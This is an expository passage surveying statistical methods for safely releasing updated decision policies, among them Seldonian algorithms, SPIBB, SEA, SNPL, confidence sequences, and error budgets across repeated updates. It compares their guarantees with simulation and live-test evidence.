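The semi-safe versions are easier to defend than their name suggests, because even the safe version's guarantee is only approximate in practice. It assumes that users' behavior is stationary, but real users change over time. Thomas and colleagues note that companies often retrain their advertising policies every day because of this. If the stationarity assumption is less accurate than the bootstrap, the bootstrap's small error may matter little by comparison.

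The choice of bound greatly affected how much data was needed in the simulated task of driving a car up a hill. The safe version never changed the policy with 50 recorded attempts, but it found improvements with 900, or 400 with cross-validation. The t-test needed less data, and the bootstrap needed the least. All three versions reached an optimal policy with 5,000 attempts.

Thomas and colleagues measured error rates with an incremental version, Daedalus2, which releases one policy after another. They tested it on the car task, on a 4 × 4 grid that a program had to cross, and on an advertising simulation built from a Fortune 20 company's data. They used the initial policy's estimated performance as the threshold. With the bootstrap, as few as 50 recorded histories were enough to confirm an improvement. They ran the advertising test to about 3,000 histories to cover the number the safe version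 needed.

The allowed error rate was 5%. No version released a worse policy on the grid or in the advertising simulation, and the error rate in the car task was below 0.6%. But the advertising result comes from only ten runs, compared with 100 for each of the others. An error can occur only when a candidate is worse than the initial policy, and on the grid, Thomas and colleagues deliberately started from a policy with room for improvement. The low rates therefore don't show how well the test would screen candidates if most of them were bad.

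### Limiting a harm that the operator names

A reminder that brings more bookings and many more complaints would pass a test on bookings alone. The operator can subtract a penalty from the reward for each complaint, but has to guess the right penalty. Suppose each complaint counts as two lost bookings. A message that adds six bookings and two complaints per 100 users still has a net gain of two bookings, so the service would release it.

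The Seldonian algorithms introduced earlier instead put a separate limit on each unwanted outcome. In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, the user supplies a measure $g$ of undesirable behaviour, and the algorithm must satisfy

$$\Pr\big(g(\mathcal{A}(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta,$$

where $D$ is the data and $\mathcal{A}(D)$ is the policy that the algorithm returns. For the message service, $g$ could be the new policy's complaint rate minus the old one's. The constraint then means that the service may increase complaints with probability at most $\delta$. If there are several unwanted outcomes, each has its own limit and its own error probability.

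This arrangement moves the difficult work from the user to the designer of the algorithm. The user has to recognise a bad outcome in a record, but doesn't need to know how often any policy would cause it. The designer has to build an algorithm whose guarantee holds for every measure the user might choose, usually by including a statistical test. Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, treat the method of Thomas and colleagues as a member of this family. In their own version for control tasks, the user marks each violation of a safety requirement and limits the expected total.

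One test of the Seldonian approach used a detailed simulator of people with type 1 diabetes. A policy determined how much insulin a person injected before a meal, and the unwanted outcome was an increase in dangerously low blood sugar. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that caused such an increase, even though its reward penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve the treatment with three to six months of data. Zero failures in 200 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%.

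The same framework also applies to predictions. Three standard methods, using entrance exam results from 43,303 students, predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the difference between the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points, with about 95% probability. This protection covers only outcomes that someone has specified.

### Keeping the old policy where data are thin

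The methods so far accept or reject a candidate as a whole. Laroche and colleagues' method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), makes the choice separately for each action in each situation. If the log contains fewer than $N_{\min}$ occurrences of an action in a situation, the new policy keeps the old policy's probability for that action there. The method can redistribute the remaining probability among the actions with enough data.

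Suppose the old policy sends older users message A 60% of the time, message B 30% and message C 10%, and the log contains only four older users who received C. With $N_{\min}=10$, the new policy keeps C at 10% and gives the other 90% to whichever of A and B looks better. A second version of SPIBB can reduce the probability of C, for instance if all four users ignored it, but cannot increase it. This version has no proof of safety, but it did better than the first in most of the experiments.

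The first version guarantees, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that the new policy's total reward is at most $\zeta$ below the old policy's, where

$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_{\min}}\ln\frac{2SA\,2^{S}}{\delta}}-\text{predicted improvement}.$$

Here $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward, $S$ is the number of situations, $A$ is the number of actions, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that determines how much future rewards count.

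This margin is far too wide to be useful at the settings used in the experiments. One experiment had 25 situations, four actions, $\gamma=0.95$ and total rewards between 0 and 1. With $N_{\min}=20$ and $\delta=0.05$, the first term of the margin is about 128, and reducing it to 0.2 would take about eight million records for each action in each situation. The evidence that SPIBB is safe with a small threshold therefore comes from the experiments rather than the theorem.

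That evidence is fairly strong for small simulated problems. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets for the 25-situation grid, where the baseline scored 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. A standard algorithm improved on the baseline on average but sometimes learned disastrous policies, because it relied on data about actions that occurred only once or twice in the log. The second version of SPIBB scored above the baseline on average even in its worst 1% of runs. In random problems with 50 situations and a very good baseline, all the other methods fell well below the baseline in their worst runs. When the baseline was poor, SPIBB was too cautious with small datasets, and the standard algorithm did better.

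The theory also assumes that the baseline policy produced the log. When Laroche and colleagues used records from a random policy instead, both versions could perform worse than the baseline with 20 or fewer recorded runs and a threshold of ten or less. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces the strict cut-off with a limit that gets tighter as the data get scarcer, and reports safer and better results with the same threshold of ten.

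| Method | What it guarantees, with probability at least $1-\delta$ | What happens when evidence is weak |
|---|---|---|
| High Confidence Policy Improvement | The new policy performs at least as well as a chosen threshold | The old policy stays for everyone |
| Seldonian algorithms | The named harm stays within its limit | The old policy stays for everyone |
| SPIBB, first version | The new policy loses at most $\zeta$ against the old one | The old policy stays for rarely tried actions only |

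The methods also handle long sequences of decisions differently. The test of Thomas and colleagues uses importance weights, which cause the difficulties described above. SPIBB avoids these weights by modeling how actions lead to new situations. Its proof therefore requires a finite list of situations and assumes that each one contains all relevant information about the past.

### Releasing new search rankings

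Search engine operators face the same decision when they want to replace the system that ranks results. Each possible ordering is an action, so even ten documents give 3.6 million actions, and the old system will have shown users very few of them. Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, propose the Safe Exploration Algorithm (SEA) for this problem. They consider CLUCB, the linear bandit algorithm described above, infeasible at this scale because it has to solve an optimisation problem before every action.

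SEA shows users the results of the current ranking policy and trains a new policy on their clicks in the background. After each click record, it computes a lower bound for the new policy and an upper bound for the current one. It releases the new policy when

$$\text{lower bound}(\pi_{\text{new}})\ge\text{upper bound}(\pi_{\text{current}}).$$

Once released, the new policy collects the data, so users see orderings that the old system would never have shown them. Jagerman and colleagues prove that, at any given time, SEA avoids releasing a worse policy with probability at least $1-2\delta$, or 90% at their setting of $\delta=0.05$. The factor of two is there because either bound can fail.

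The one-test rule makes two weaknesses in SEA's proof easy to see. The proof uses bounds meant for a policy chosen in advance, but SEA computes the bound from the same records it used to train the new policy. SEA also repeats the comparison after every record, and the 90% confidence level does not cover all these comparisons together.

SEA never performed worse than the baseline in experiments on three text classification datasets and three ranking datasets, with simulated users who clicked on the top ten results. In the hardest condition, users clicked on 40% of the irrelevant documents they looked at and 60% of the most relevant ones. On one ranking dataset, this noise made an ordinary online learner worse than the baseline early on, while SEA correctly kept the baseline. On the other two ranking datasets, SEA never released a new ranking, although the online learner safely found better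 rankings.

Later work builds the caution into the training of the ranking policy. Users look at the top of a list more than the bottom, so counterfactual learning to rank gives more weight to clicks on positions that people rarely see. If users look at the fifth result a fifth as often as the first, a click there counts five times as much. Like other importance weights, these can make estimates unstable when the log is small. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) derives a bound on a new ranking's true performance and trains the policy to maximise that bound instead of the estimate. This guarantees that the new policy will be at least as good as the one in production.

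The method first appeared in *Safe Deployment for Counterfactual Learning to Rank with Exposure-Based Risk Minimization* (2023). Exposure is the chance that users see a document, and the bound becomes more pessimistic the more the new ranking's distribution of exposure differs from the old one's. *Practical and Robust Safety Guarantees for Advanced Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2024) extends such guarantees to more advanced ways of correcting for users' behaviour.

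### Do strict tests refuse too many good updates?

Jagerman and colleagues also ran a version of SEA without confidence bounds, which releases the new policy as soon as its estimated performance is higher than the current policy's. This version never fell below the baseline either, and it often outperformed SEA. On one text dataset with noise-free rewards, it had gained 947 correct answers over the baseline after 10,000 rounds, compared with 573 for SEA. After a million rounds, the gains were about 322,000 for this version and 282,000 for SEA.

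The message service example shows where this difference comes from. Suppose a tenth of users received a new message, the test set has 4,000 records, and the threshold is 0.5, the old message's success rate. With $\delta=0.05$ and the normal approximation, the chances of release are roughly as follows.

| True success rate of the new message | Release if the lower bound reaches 0.5 | Release if the estimate reaches 0.5 |
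|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.49 | 3% | 38% |
| 0.44 | 0.02% | 3% |

The strict test misses half of the chances to release a clearly better message. A test that uses the estimate alone finds nearly all of them and still rejects almost every clearly worse message. It mostly errs by approving messages only slightly below the threshold, which do little damage per user. That may explain why the version of SEA without bounds looked safe. Its baselines were also weak because Jagerman and colleagues had trained them on 1% or less of the data, so most new policies were probably better.

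The case for a strict test is stronger when good candidates are rare. If 95 of every 100 candidates had a true rate of 0.49 and the other five had 0.56, relying on estimates would lead the service to release about 36 of the worse candidates and five of the better ones. The strict test would release about two or three of each.

Refusing a better message also loses bookings. If the service has 10,000 users a month and only a tenth of them receive that message, each month of delay means 540 fewer bookings. To have a 90% chance of approving the message, the service would need about 12,600 test records, or 15,700 records in total if it sets aside a fifth for the search. If the improvement were half as large, it would need roughly four times as many records.

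In Laroche and colleagues' comparison, two of the competing methods came with a safety test that failed every time, so their results were reported without applying it. The method of Thomas and colleagues did best with $\delta=0.9$, which allows it to be wrong nine times out of ten.

A service can reduce refusals without accepting more risk by using its data better. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, address the case of many candidates and small effects. They distinguish a goal outcome, which the service wants to improve, from guardrail outcomes, which it must not damage. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ here is the error probability, every guardrail must satisfy

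$$V_j(\pi)\ge(1+w_j)\,V_j(\pi_0).$$

Here $V_j(\pi)$ is the average of outcome $j$ under policy $\pi$, and $w_j$ sets the permitted change. If $w_j=-0.1$, for example, the outcome may fall by up to 10%. Outcomes that should stay low, such as costs, have an upper limit instead.

SNPL uses the whole dataset both to choose policies and to test them. It computes a lower bound for each candidate, adds random noise to both the bound and the threshold, and shortlists the candidates that pass. It then computes new bounds for the shortlist only and releases the policy with the best goal outcome among those that meet every guardrail. If no policy meets them all, SNPL keeps the old policy.

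The noise makes it safe to use the data twice. With it, changing one user's record alters the probability of any given shortlist by at most a small factor, $e^{\epsilon}$. The shortlist therefore can't depend much on accidents in the data, and a slightly stricter test is enough to correct for the selection. At the settings used by Cho and colleagues, the test lowers the allowed error probability from 10% to about 8%, and the method divides that 8% among at most ten policies instead of thousands.

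Cho and colleagues based their main test on a randomised trial of text messages at a large technology company. The goal was to retain more users without raising message costs by more than 50%. They used most of the 1.2 million records to build 2,949 candidate policies, which left about 13,000 records for choosing and testing a policy. They drew samples from these 13,000 records and counted how often SNPL, data splitting and a Bonferroni correction over all candidates each released a new policy. They also created an artificial problem with much larger effects relative to the noise.

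| Test | Candidates | SNPL | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text messages, 12,000 records | 2,949 | 99% | 34% |
| Artificial problem, 1,000 records | 2,500 | 20% | 54% |
| Artificial problem, 1,000 records | 500 | 19% | 63% |

SNPL never released a policy that broke a guardrail in these tests. Splitting the data did badly in the trial because the policy that looked best in one part often looked unsafe in the other. Up to 44% of the policies released after a split broke a guardrail when the bounds were approximate and there were 500 records or fewer.

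SNPL thus helps a lot when effects are small and there are many candidates, but it can be the worst choice when effects are clear. The trial also favoured SNPL by leaving only about 1% of the records for the release decision. With approximate bounds, 4,000 records were enough for the Bonferroni correction to produce a larger average improvement than SNPL.

Another way to get more updates approved is to propose less ambitious ones. In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026) first find all the policies that look nearly as good as the best one. Where these policies disagree about a user, the learner abstains and the old policy decides. For example, if one policy would send the new message to everyone under 50 and another to everyone under 60, users in their fifties would be treated as before. A bonus for abstaining controls how often the learner abstains. The method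 tries five sizes of bonus, tests each resulting policy on separate data with a fifth of the total allowed error probability, and releases the first that passes.

Dividing the error probability by five doubles the number of records needed for a given improvement and level of noise. Abstaining can compensate, because the new policy then differs from the old one only where the evidence agrees. In Sawarni and colleagues' simulations with two treatments and at least 1,000 records, abstaining improved on the baseline more often than either version of Thomas and colleagues' test, and the share of wrong releases stayed within 5%. With 500 records or fewer, picking the policy with the highest estimate and testing it once worked better. Sawarni and colleagues tested safe policy improvement only on synthetic data, so these gains are less certain than their size suggests.

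Prinster and colleagues release an update partially instead of accepting or refusing it outright. They limit how many times more often the new policy can take any action than the safe policy does. With a limit of three, the new policy can take an action up to 30% of the time if the safe policy takes it 10% of the time. The method starts close to the safe policy and raises the limit as long as the estimated harm, plus a margin, stays within the operator's tolerance. It stops at the first violation, which avoids the bias of searching all the candidates for one that happens to look safe. In a test on designing biological molecules, a moderate limit on harm improved the results because the learner wasted fewer trials on designs that could not work.

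## Do the guarantees survive repeated updates?

A release test with $\delta=0.05$ lets a bad policy through at most 5% of the time. An online learner needs such a test again and again, because it proposes a new policy whenever it has learned something. Suppose a service tests fourteen bad candidates on separate data, and each has the full 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is

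$$1-0.95^{14}\approx 51\%.$$

At one update every five hours, roughly the pace of the code editor Cursor, a service runs about 1,750 tests a year. A guarantee of 95% for each update then allows up to

$$1{,}752\times0.05\approx 88$$

bad releases a year on average.

This worst case requires every candidate to be just below the threshold. In the earlier example with 4,000 test records, a message with a success rate of 0.49 passed the strict test 3% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.44 passed 0.02% of the time. A year of candidates at 0.49 would therefore lead to about 50 bad releases, while a year at 0.44 would probably lead to none.

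### One guarantee per iteration

Thomas and colleagues turned their release test into a loop called Daedalus, after the craftsman in Greek myth who urged his son Icarus to be careful. The algorithm keeps a list of approved policies, which at first contains only the original one. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Daedalus runs the listed policy with the highest estimated performance for a fixed number of users and divides their records between its training set and its test set.
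2. It chooses and tests one candidate, as in a single release test.
3. If the candidate passes and its estimated performance is higher than that of every listed policy, Daedalus adds it to the list and empties the test set.

The probability of approving a policy below the threshold is at most $\delta$ in each iteration. For $k$ iterations, the paper gives a combined bound of $\min\{1, 2\delta\}$, which is almost certainly a misprint for $\min\{1, k\delta\}$. With $\delta=0.05$, the printed bound is 10% for any number of iterations, but fourteen independent tests can have a 51% chance of at least one error. The paper argues that two tests can have a combined error rate of $2\delta$, and the same argument gives $k\delta$ for $k$ tests. This corrected bound reaches 100% after twenty iterations, so from then on it guarantees nothing about the run as a whole.

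Updating in small steps can also produce a better policy. On the simulated car task, a single update based on 200 recorded attempts reached an average score of about 0.6. Daedalus2, a variant of the loop, reached between 0.7 and 0.86 with the same number of attempts, because each improved policy collected more informative data for the next update.

### When each release becomes the new baseline

Thomas and colleagues compared every candidate with the original policy. A service might instead compare each one with the policy it released last. If the test tolerates a small loss, the losses can then compound. With a tolerance of 1% and a hundred releases, the remaining performance could be as low as

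$$0.99^{100}\approx 37\%$$

of the original. The message service would fall from a success rate of 0.5 to 0.18, even if every test gave the right answer. With a fixed baseline and the same tolerance, no correctly approved message could have a rate below 0.495.

Drug regulators call this problem "bio-creep". It can arise when each new drug only has to be almost as good as the one approved before it. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied whether the same would happen to diagnostic software that its manufacturer updates repeatedly. In their simulations, they judged each model by how often it detected a condition and how often it raised false alarms. An update was acceptable if it improved one of these rates and worsened the other by at most five percentage points.

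In one simulation, the manufacturer's proposals got slightly worse over time. Each one lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the two measures switched with each proposal. Every step was acceptable, but two steps together made the model worse on both. In another simulation, the proposals improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The table shows the share of healthy patients whom the final model classified correctly, averaged over 50 runs.

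| What the test compares each update with | Proposals slowly get worse | Proposals improve, then fall and rise |
|---|---|---|
| The last approved model | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| The first model | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Every model approved so far | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| No updates allowed | 0.79 | 0.70 |

A fixed baseline prevented most of the drift in the first simulation but did badly in the second. Once the model was much better than the original, a proposal worse than the current model could still beat the original and pass, so the software lost some of its gains. In the message service, a fixed threshold of 0.5 would allow a message with a rate of 0.51 to replace one with a rate of 0.6. Daedalus partly protects against this by also requiring the candidate's estimated performance to be the highest so far, but that check includes no margin for error.

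Comparing each update with every earlier approved model worked well in both simulations. The method tests the candidate against the oldest model first and stops at the first failure. This fixed order lets it use the full error probability for each comparison without raising the chance of a bad approval. However, it makes slower progress when the proposals are good. When every proposal was four points better than the current model, the average score over the whole period was 0.75 with this method and 0.77 when the test used only the last approved model. The method in the table also limits errors across rounds, which accounts for part of the delay.

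*Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (Cohen, Yu and Wright, 2018) uses a threshold that rises as the policies improve. Before each round of tests, the method sets the threshold to a lower bound on the average performance of all policies deployed so far. This average lags behind the latest policy. After equal periods with success rates of 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6, the threshold would be at most about 0.55, so the service could still lose some of its progress. The method also deploys several approved policies side by side to collect more varied data. In a simulated grid, it found an optimal policy after 16 rounds on average, compared with 22 for a version that deployed one policy at a time. Its error rate was well below 5%, but the guarantee again covers only one round at a time.

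### When old test data judge new candidates

Daedalus empties its test set after each approval, while Daedalus2 keeps all the old test records. If each update brings 4,000 test records and every candidate passes, Daedalus tests the tenth candidate on 4,000 records and Daedalus2 tests it on 40,000, which makes Daedalus2's margin about two thirds narrower.

But the old records have already influenced the choice of the next candidate. Suppose the users in the first test set happened to respond unusually well to friendly messages. A friendly message passes the test, and the service starts sending it. The next candidate comes from the data collected with this message, so it is likely to be friendly too. Daedalus2 then tests it partly on the records from that first test set. Thomas and colleagues compare this to using data to choose a hypothesis and then testing the hypothesis on the same data.

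They accepted the problem because they expected its effect to be small. The old test records affect later candidates mainly through the decision to approve or refuse a policy, while the larger test set is a clear benefit. They also expected their concentration inequality, which is very conservative, to more than offset the error. The low error rates in their experiments, which used Daedalus2, are consistent with this. The argument is weaker for the bootstrap, which had an error rate of about 5% even without reused data and so has little margin for additional error. With the concentration inequality, the formal guarantee for Daedalus2 holds only until the policy first changes.

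*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) deals with the same temptation where labelled data are expensive. Developers who see detailed results can gradually learn the peculiarities of the test set and adapt their modifications to it. One remedy is to tell them only whether each modification passed. Each test then has two possible outcomes, and the developer's possible choices form a tree. Ten tests can lead to at most

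$$2^{10}-1=1{,}023$$

different candidates, provided that the developer learns nothing else from the test records.

A service could divide $\delta$ equally among all 1,023 and be protected whichever path it took. With Hoeffding's inequality, the number of records needed for a given margin is proportional to $\ln(1/\delta)$, so the test set would have to be 3.3 times as large as for a single test. Ten separate test sets, each with a tenth of $\delta$, would need about 18 times as many records in total as a single test. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* presents a method intended to need even less data by using the similarity that successive versions of a model tend to have.

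The simplest remedy is to collect fresh data for every test. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) requires the developer to finalize the candidate before drawing the data that will test it. Wu, Yin and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on an image classifier. The first candidate was 11.7 percentage points better than the existing model on the development data and 11.9 points better on the fresh test data, so it passed. The next candidate was 0.43 points better on the development data but 0.02 points worse on fresh data, so it failed.

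A service with frequent updates may not have enough users to run every test on fresh records. If each test needs 4,000 fresh records, 1,750 tests a year need about seven million. A service with 10,000 users a month collects 120,000 records a year, enough for thirty tests.

### Dividing the error probability over all future tests

Even with fresh data, the errors of separate tests still add up. The service can limit their total by giving each test a smaller error probability than the last. One schedule that Wu, Yin and colleagues discuss gives test number $k$ the error probability

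$$\delta_k=\frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}=\delta\left(\frac1k-\frac1{k+1}\right).$$

In the sum of these terms, the second part of each term cancels the first part of the next, so the total never exceeds $\delta$. The probability of ever approving a bad candidate is therefore at most $\delta$, however many tests the developer runs. The tests need not be independent, but each must be valid given everything that happened before it, including how the developer chose the candidate.

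Wu, Yin and colleagues compare each candidate with the current policy and approve it only if the data show an improvement. This also prevents baseline drift. As long as the performance measure stays the same, the probability that no release ever worsens performance is at least $1-\delta$.

The price is that later tests need more evidence. The table shows the schedule for $\delta=0.05$, again using Hoeffding's inequality.

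| Test number | Error probability allowed | Records needed, relative to a single test at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 1.2 times |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 2.6 times |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 4.1 times |
| 1,752 | 0.000000016 | 6.0 times |

If the number of tests is fixed in advance at 1,752, the service can divide $\delta$ equally among them. Each test then needs about 3.5 times as many records as a single test that uses all of $\delta$.

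If the amount of data per test cannot grow, the service will miss more good updates. Wu, Yin and colleagues calculated the chance of approving a modest improvement with at most 512 observations. It was 28.7% at an error probability of 5% and 4.6% at the smaller error probability allowed for the tenth test. Their choice of test explains part of that low rate, but even the best possible test would have approved the improvement at most 14.6% of the time at that error probability. They also prove that a schedule of this kind will eventually stop approving anything if the evidence in each test has a fixed maximum strength.

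In simulations of 40 rounds, Wu, Yin and colleagues compared their stricter schedule with a test that used 5% every time. The constant 5% test approved at least one update wrongly in 3.4% to 4.0% of runs, compared with 0.15% to 0.2% for the schedule. Almost all of the difference came from approving updates that had no effect, which counts as an error because they are not improvements. Harmful approvals were extremely rare under both methods, so the schedule prevented almost no harm in these simulations. It also needed more data and ended with lower performance in all four settings. The schedule would matter more for a service with many slightly harmful candidates.

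The constant 5% also did far better than its worst case, in which forty independent tests of bad candidates would produce at least one error in 87% of runs. The test was probably quite cautious, and a preliminary check had already removed some candidates. In a separate experiment on settings for a numerical calculation, skipping the release test and approving every candidate that passed an eight-sample preliminary check led to a harmful update in 76.5% of runs. Neither a constant 5% nor the schedule made any errors in 2,000 runs. The schedule used about nine times as many samples as the preliminary check alone, and the share of problems solved rose from 75.8% to 77.7%.

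A service might want to restart the schedule when the allowed errors become too small. If it restarts every month, each month has its own 5% risk, and the chance of at least one bad release in a year could reach 46% even if the months are independent.

Feng and colleagues use a weaker guarantee that lets the service recover its error probability. They limit the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window, so a test stops counting once it leaves the window. In their simulations, the limit was 0.2 bad approvals in about fifteen rounds. With an update every five hours, this would still allow more than 20 bad releases a year on average. Another version gives back error probability whenever a model proves better than the previous benchmark. They acknowledge that neither version can limit errors indefinitely without a large loss of performance. They suggest that a regulator who wants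 both lasting control and fast approval might have human experts do a thorough review every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic policy.

### How to look at the data at any time

So far, each candidate has had one test on a fixed amount of data. In practice, an analyst who gets an unclear result will want to collect more data and test again. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, explain that this invalidates an ordinary confidence interval, because the sample size then depends on the earlier results. If a service recalculated a standard 95% interval after every user and never stopped, the interval would eventually exclude the true value.

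A confidence sequence solves this problem. For a policy with true value $V$, an ordinary interval $C_n$ satisfies

$$\Pr(V\in C_n)\ge1-\delta\quad\text{for each fixed } n,$$

whereas a confidence sequence satisfies

$$\Pr(V\in C_t\text{ for every }t)\ge1-\delta.$$

The service can therefore check the sequence after every user and stop whenever it likes.

Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, construct such sequences from logged data by imagining a gambler. To test whether the new policy's value could be $v$, the gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against it. After each record, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

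$$1+\lambda_i(w_i r_i-v),$$

where $w_i r_i$ is the weighted outcome from off-policy evaluation and $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet. The gambler must choose $\lambda_i$ before seeing the record and can never bet so much that the wealth becomes negative.

If $v$ is the true value, the weighted outcomes average $v$ and the game is fair. A gambler in a fair game has at most a one in twenty chance of ever turning one unit into twenty. If the chance were higher, the gambler could stop on reaching twenty and average more than one unit, which a fair game does not allow. This bound, called Ville's inequality, holds however long the game lasts. With $\delta=0.05$, the service can therefore reject any value $v$ against which the gambler's wealth has reached 20. The values it has not rejected form the confidence sequence.

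Suppose a tenth of the message service's users receive the new message and 56% of them book. To show that the new message beats the baseline, the gambler bets against $v=0.5$ with $\lambda=0.0125$. Each booking after a new message multiplies the wealth by 1.119, and every other record multiplies it by 0.994. The wealth reaches 20 after a little over 8,000 records on average, about twice the 4,000 needed for a single check. A real gambler would have to learn the best bet from earlier records. The full method of Karampatziakis and colleagues also places a second bet on the weights, which should average 1, and this narrows the intervals.

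The sequence protects against repeated looks at one candidate, but a service that tests many candidates still has to divide $\delta$ among them. Wu, Yin and colleagues combine the two methods by raising the wealth that each new candidate must reach. With their schedule and $\delta=0.05$, the required wealth is 40 for the first candidate, 120 for the second and 2,200 for the tenth. At the betting rate in the example, the tenth candidate would need about 21,000 users.

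### Gated deployment

Karampatziakis and colleagues use confidence sequences for what they call gated deployment. The old policy keeps serving users, and the service uses the resulting log to compute a confidence sequence for the new policy's value minus the old one's. The service releases the new policy as soon as the whole interval is above zero and discards it if the whole interval falls below zero. While the interval contains zero, the service keeps collecting data.

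One test of the idea used images of handwritten digits, where each policy had to name the digit and was told only whether it was right. The new policy was right about 17 percentage points more often than the old one. With an error probability of 1%, the off-policy confidence sequence, averaged over five runs, needed 657 images to show that the new policy was better. A standard A/B test, which gives each policy half of the cases, needed 440 images when analysed with its own confidence sequence.

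The off-policy method took longer because importance weights make the outcomes more variable, but it never had to deploy the new policy before deciding. The A/B test used the new policy for 220 images, and results on those images would have suffered if the policy had been worse. The off-policy method still required some exploration, because the old policy had to choose a random digit 10% of the time to provide overlap, or about 66 times before the decision. A difference of 17 points is also unusually easy to detect, and a service with smaller improvements would have to wait much longer.

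This version assumes that the old policy stays fixed while it collects data. Waudby-Smith and colleagues remove that restriction, so the logging policy can be an online learner that changes after every user. The service must know the probability of each action at the moment the learner chose it. Their bounds also depend on how much the weighted outcomes vary, rather than on the largest possible weight. Suppose most patients receive a new treatment with probability 1/5, but a small high-risk group receives it with probability 1/1,000. Most patients who receive it have a weight of 5, while a few could have a weight of 1,000. Bounds that depend on the largest possible weight would be very wide because of those few patients.

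Overlap is still essential, which rules out data from UCB and similar algorithms. Past data fully determines which action UCB picks, so every other action has probability zero. The UCB-based conservative algorithms described earlier would have to add some randomness before their logs could support gated deployment. Thompson sampling, which chooses each action with the probability that it is the best, can work if the service can calculate those probabilities.

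Waudby-Smith and colleagues can also bound a policy's average value up to the present when that value changes over time, but the bound does not guarantee the policy's performance after release. It shows what would have happened if the new policy had run from the start only if users' responses do not depend on what the service did to earlier users. This condition fails when one policy's messages change how people respond to the next policy.

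## How do the methods perform in live services?

Researchers can test a learning algorithm in a simulation, on stored records or on live users. In a simulation, they write the rule for how users respond, so they know the right answer and can repeat the test thousands of times. In a replay, the algorithm runs on stored records of real people, who responded to an earlier system and cannot react to the new one. In live use, the algorithm decides what real people receive, and only this test shows the effect of software faults, late data and users who change their habits.

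Most of the evidence for the formal guarantees comes from simulations, including most tests of conservative bandits and per-round limits, the insulin experiment and SPIBB's 100,000 datasets. A smaller part uses real records, such as the randomised trial of text messages that Cho and colleagues replayed and the joke ratings that Garcelon and colleagues used. No algorithm with a guarantee chose what a live user received in any of these experiments. The live evidence covers off-policy estimates, which companies have compared with live tests, and learning algorithms that ran with other safeguards.

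### Do offline estimates agree with live tests?

Companies often estimate a new policy's performance from their logs and then compare it with the old policy in a live A/B test. In *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018) made an early comparison of such estimates with live results, using 39 A/B tests at the advertising company Criteo with a few hundred billion product recommendations in total.

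Each action was a ranked list of products, so the importance weights varied enormously. For one of the tests, Gilotte and colleagues looked for a cap on the weights that would let them detect an improvement of 1%. The cap had to be below about 100 to keep random error small enough, but above $10^{23}$ to do the same for the possible bias. Without a cap, the confidence intervals were too wide to support any decision.

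They settled on a cap of 100 and tried to correct for the reward that it removes. The simplest correction rescales the estimate for all users at once, which can mislead if the cap affects some users more than others. Suppose 10% of customers are registered and bring in 10 each under the old policy and 12 under the new one, while all others bring in 1 under both. The new policy is better, with an average of 2.1 against 1.9. If the cap removes 30% of the weight for registered customers and none for the others, the rescaled estimate is

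$$\frac{0.1\times0.7\times12+0.9\times1}{0.1\times0.7+0.9}\approx1.8,$$

and the new policy looks worse. Rescaling each group separately gives the right answer.

| Correction for the cap | Correlation with live results | Approved updates that the live test confirmed | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.15 | 28% | 64% |
| One for all users | 0.24 | 47% | 33% |
| One for each group of similar situations | 0.36 | 53% | 28% |
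| One for each situation | 0.49 | 56% | 16% |

These figures are rough because they come from only 39 tests. Even with the best correction, live tests failed to confirm 44% of the updates that the offline estimate favoured. Some of these may have been real improvements that the live tests were too noisy to detect. The 44% is also not comparable with $\delta$, because it depends on how many of the candidate updates were good.

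Criteo could tolerate wrong approvals because a live test followed. A bad policy would run only for the duration of that test, while a missed improvement was lost for good, so Gilotte and colleagues considered missed improvements much worse. A service that released policies based on its logs alone, without a live test, would consider wrong approvals worse.

Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko (2024) made a later comparison in *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric*. They count Criteo's study and a 2019 study of playlist recommendations by Gruson and colleagues among several successes in a field where offline methods have seldom matched live results well. Their own data came from a live test of one ranking change on a short-video platform with over 40 million users.

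Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) adds up users' positive reactions, giving more weight to items that the new ranking would place where people are likely to see them. Under several assumptions, it is an importance-weighted estimate of the live reward. For explicit reactions such as likes in the main feed, its daily values correlated with the live results at 0.98 under the old ranking and 0.91 under the new one. For implicit reactions, such as watching a video to the end, the correlations were 0.70 and 0.17. Users leave the main feed when they click on a video, which violates the assumption that reactions to different videos are independent. Each correlation is based on at most seven daily values.

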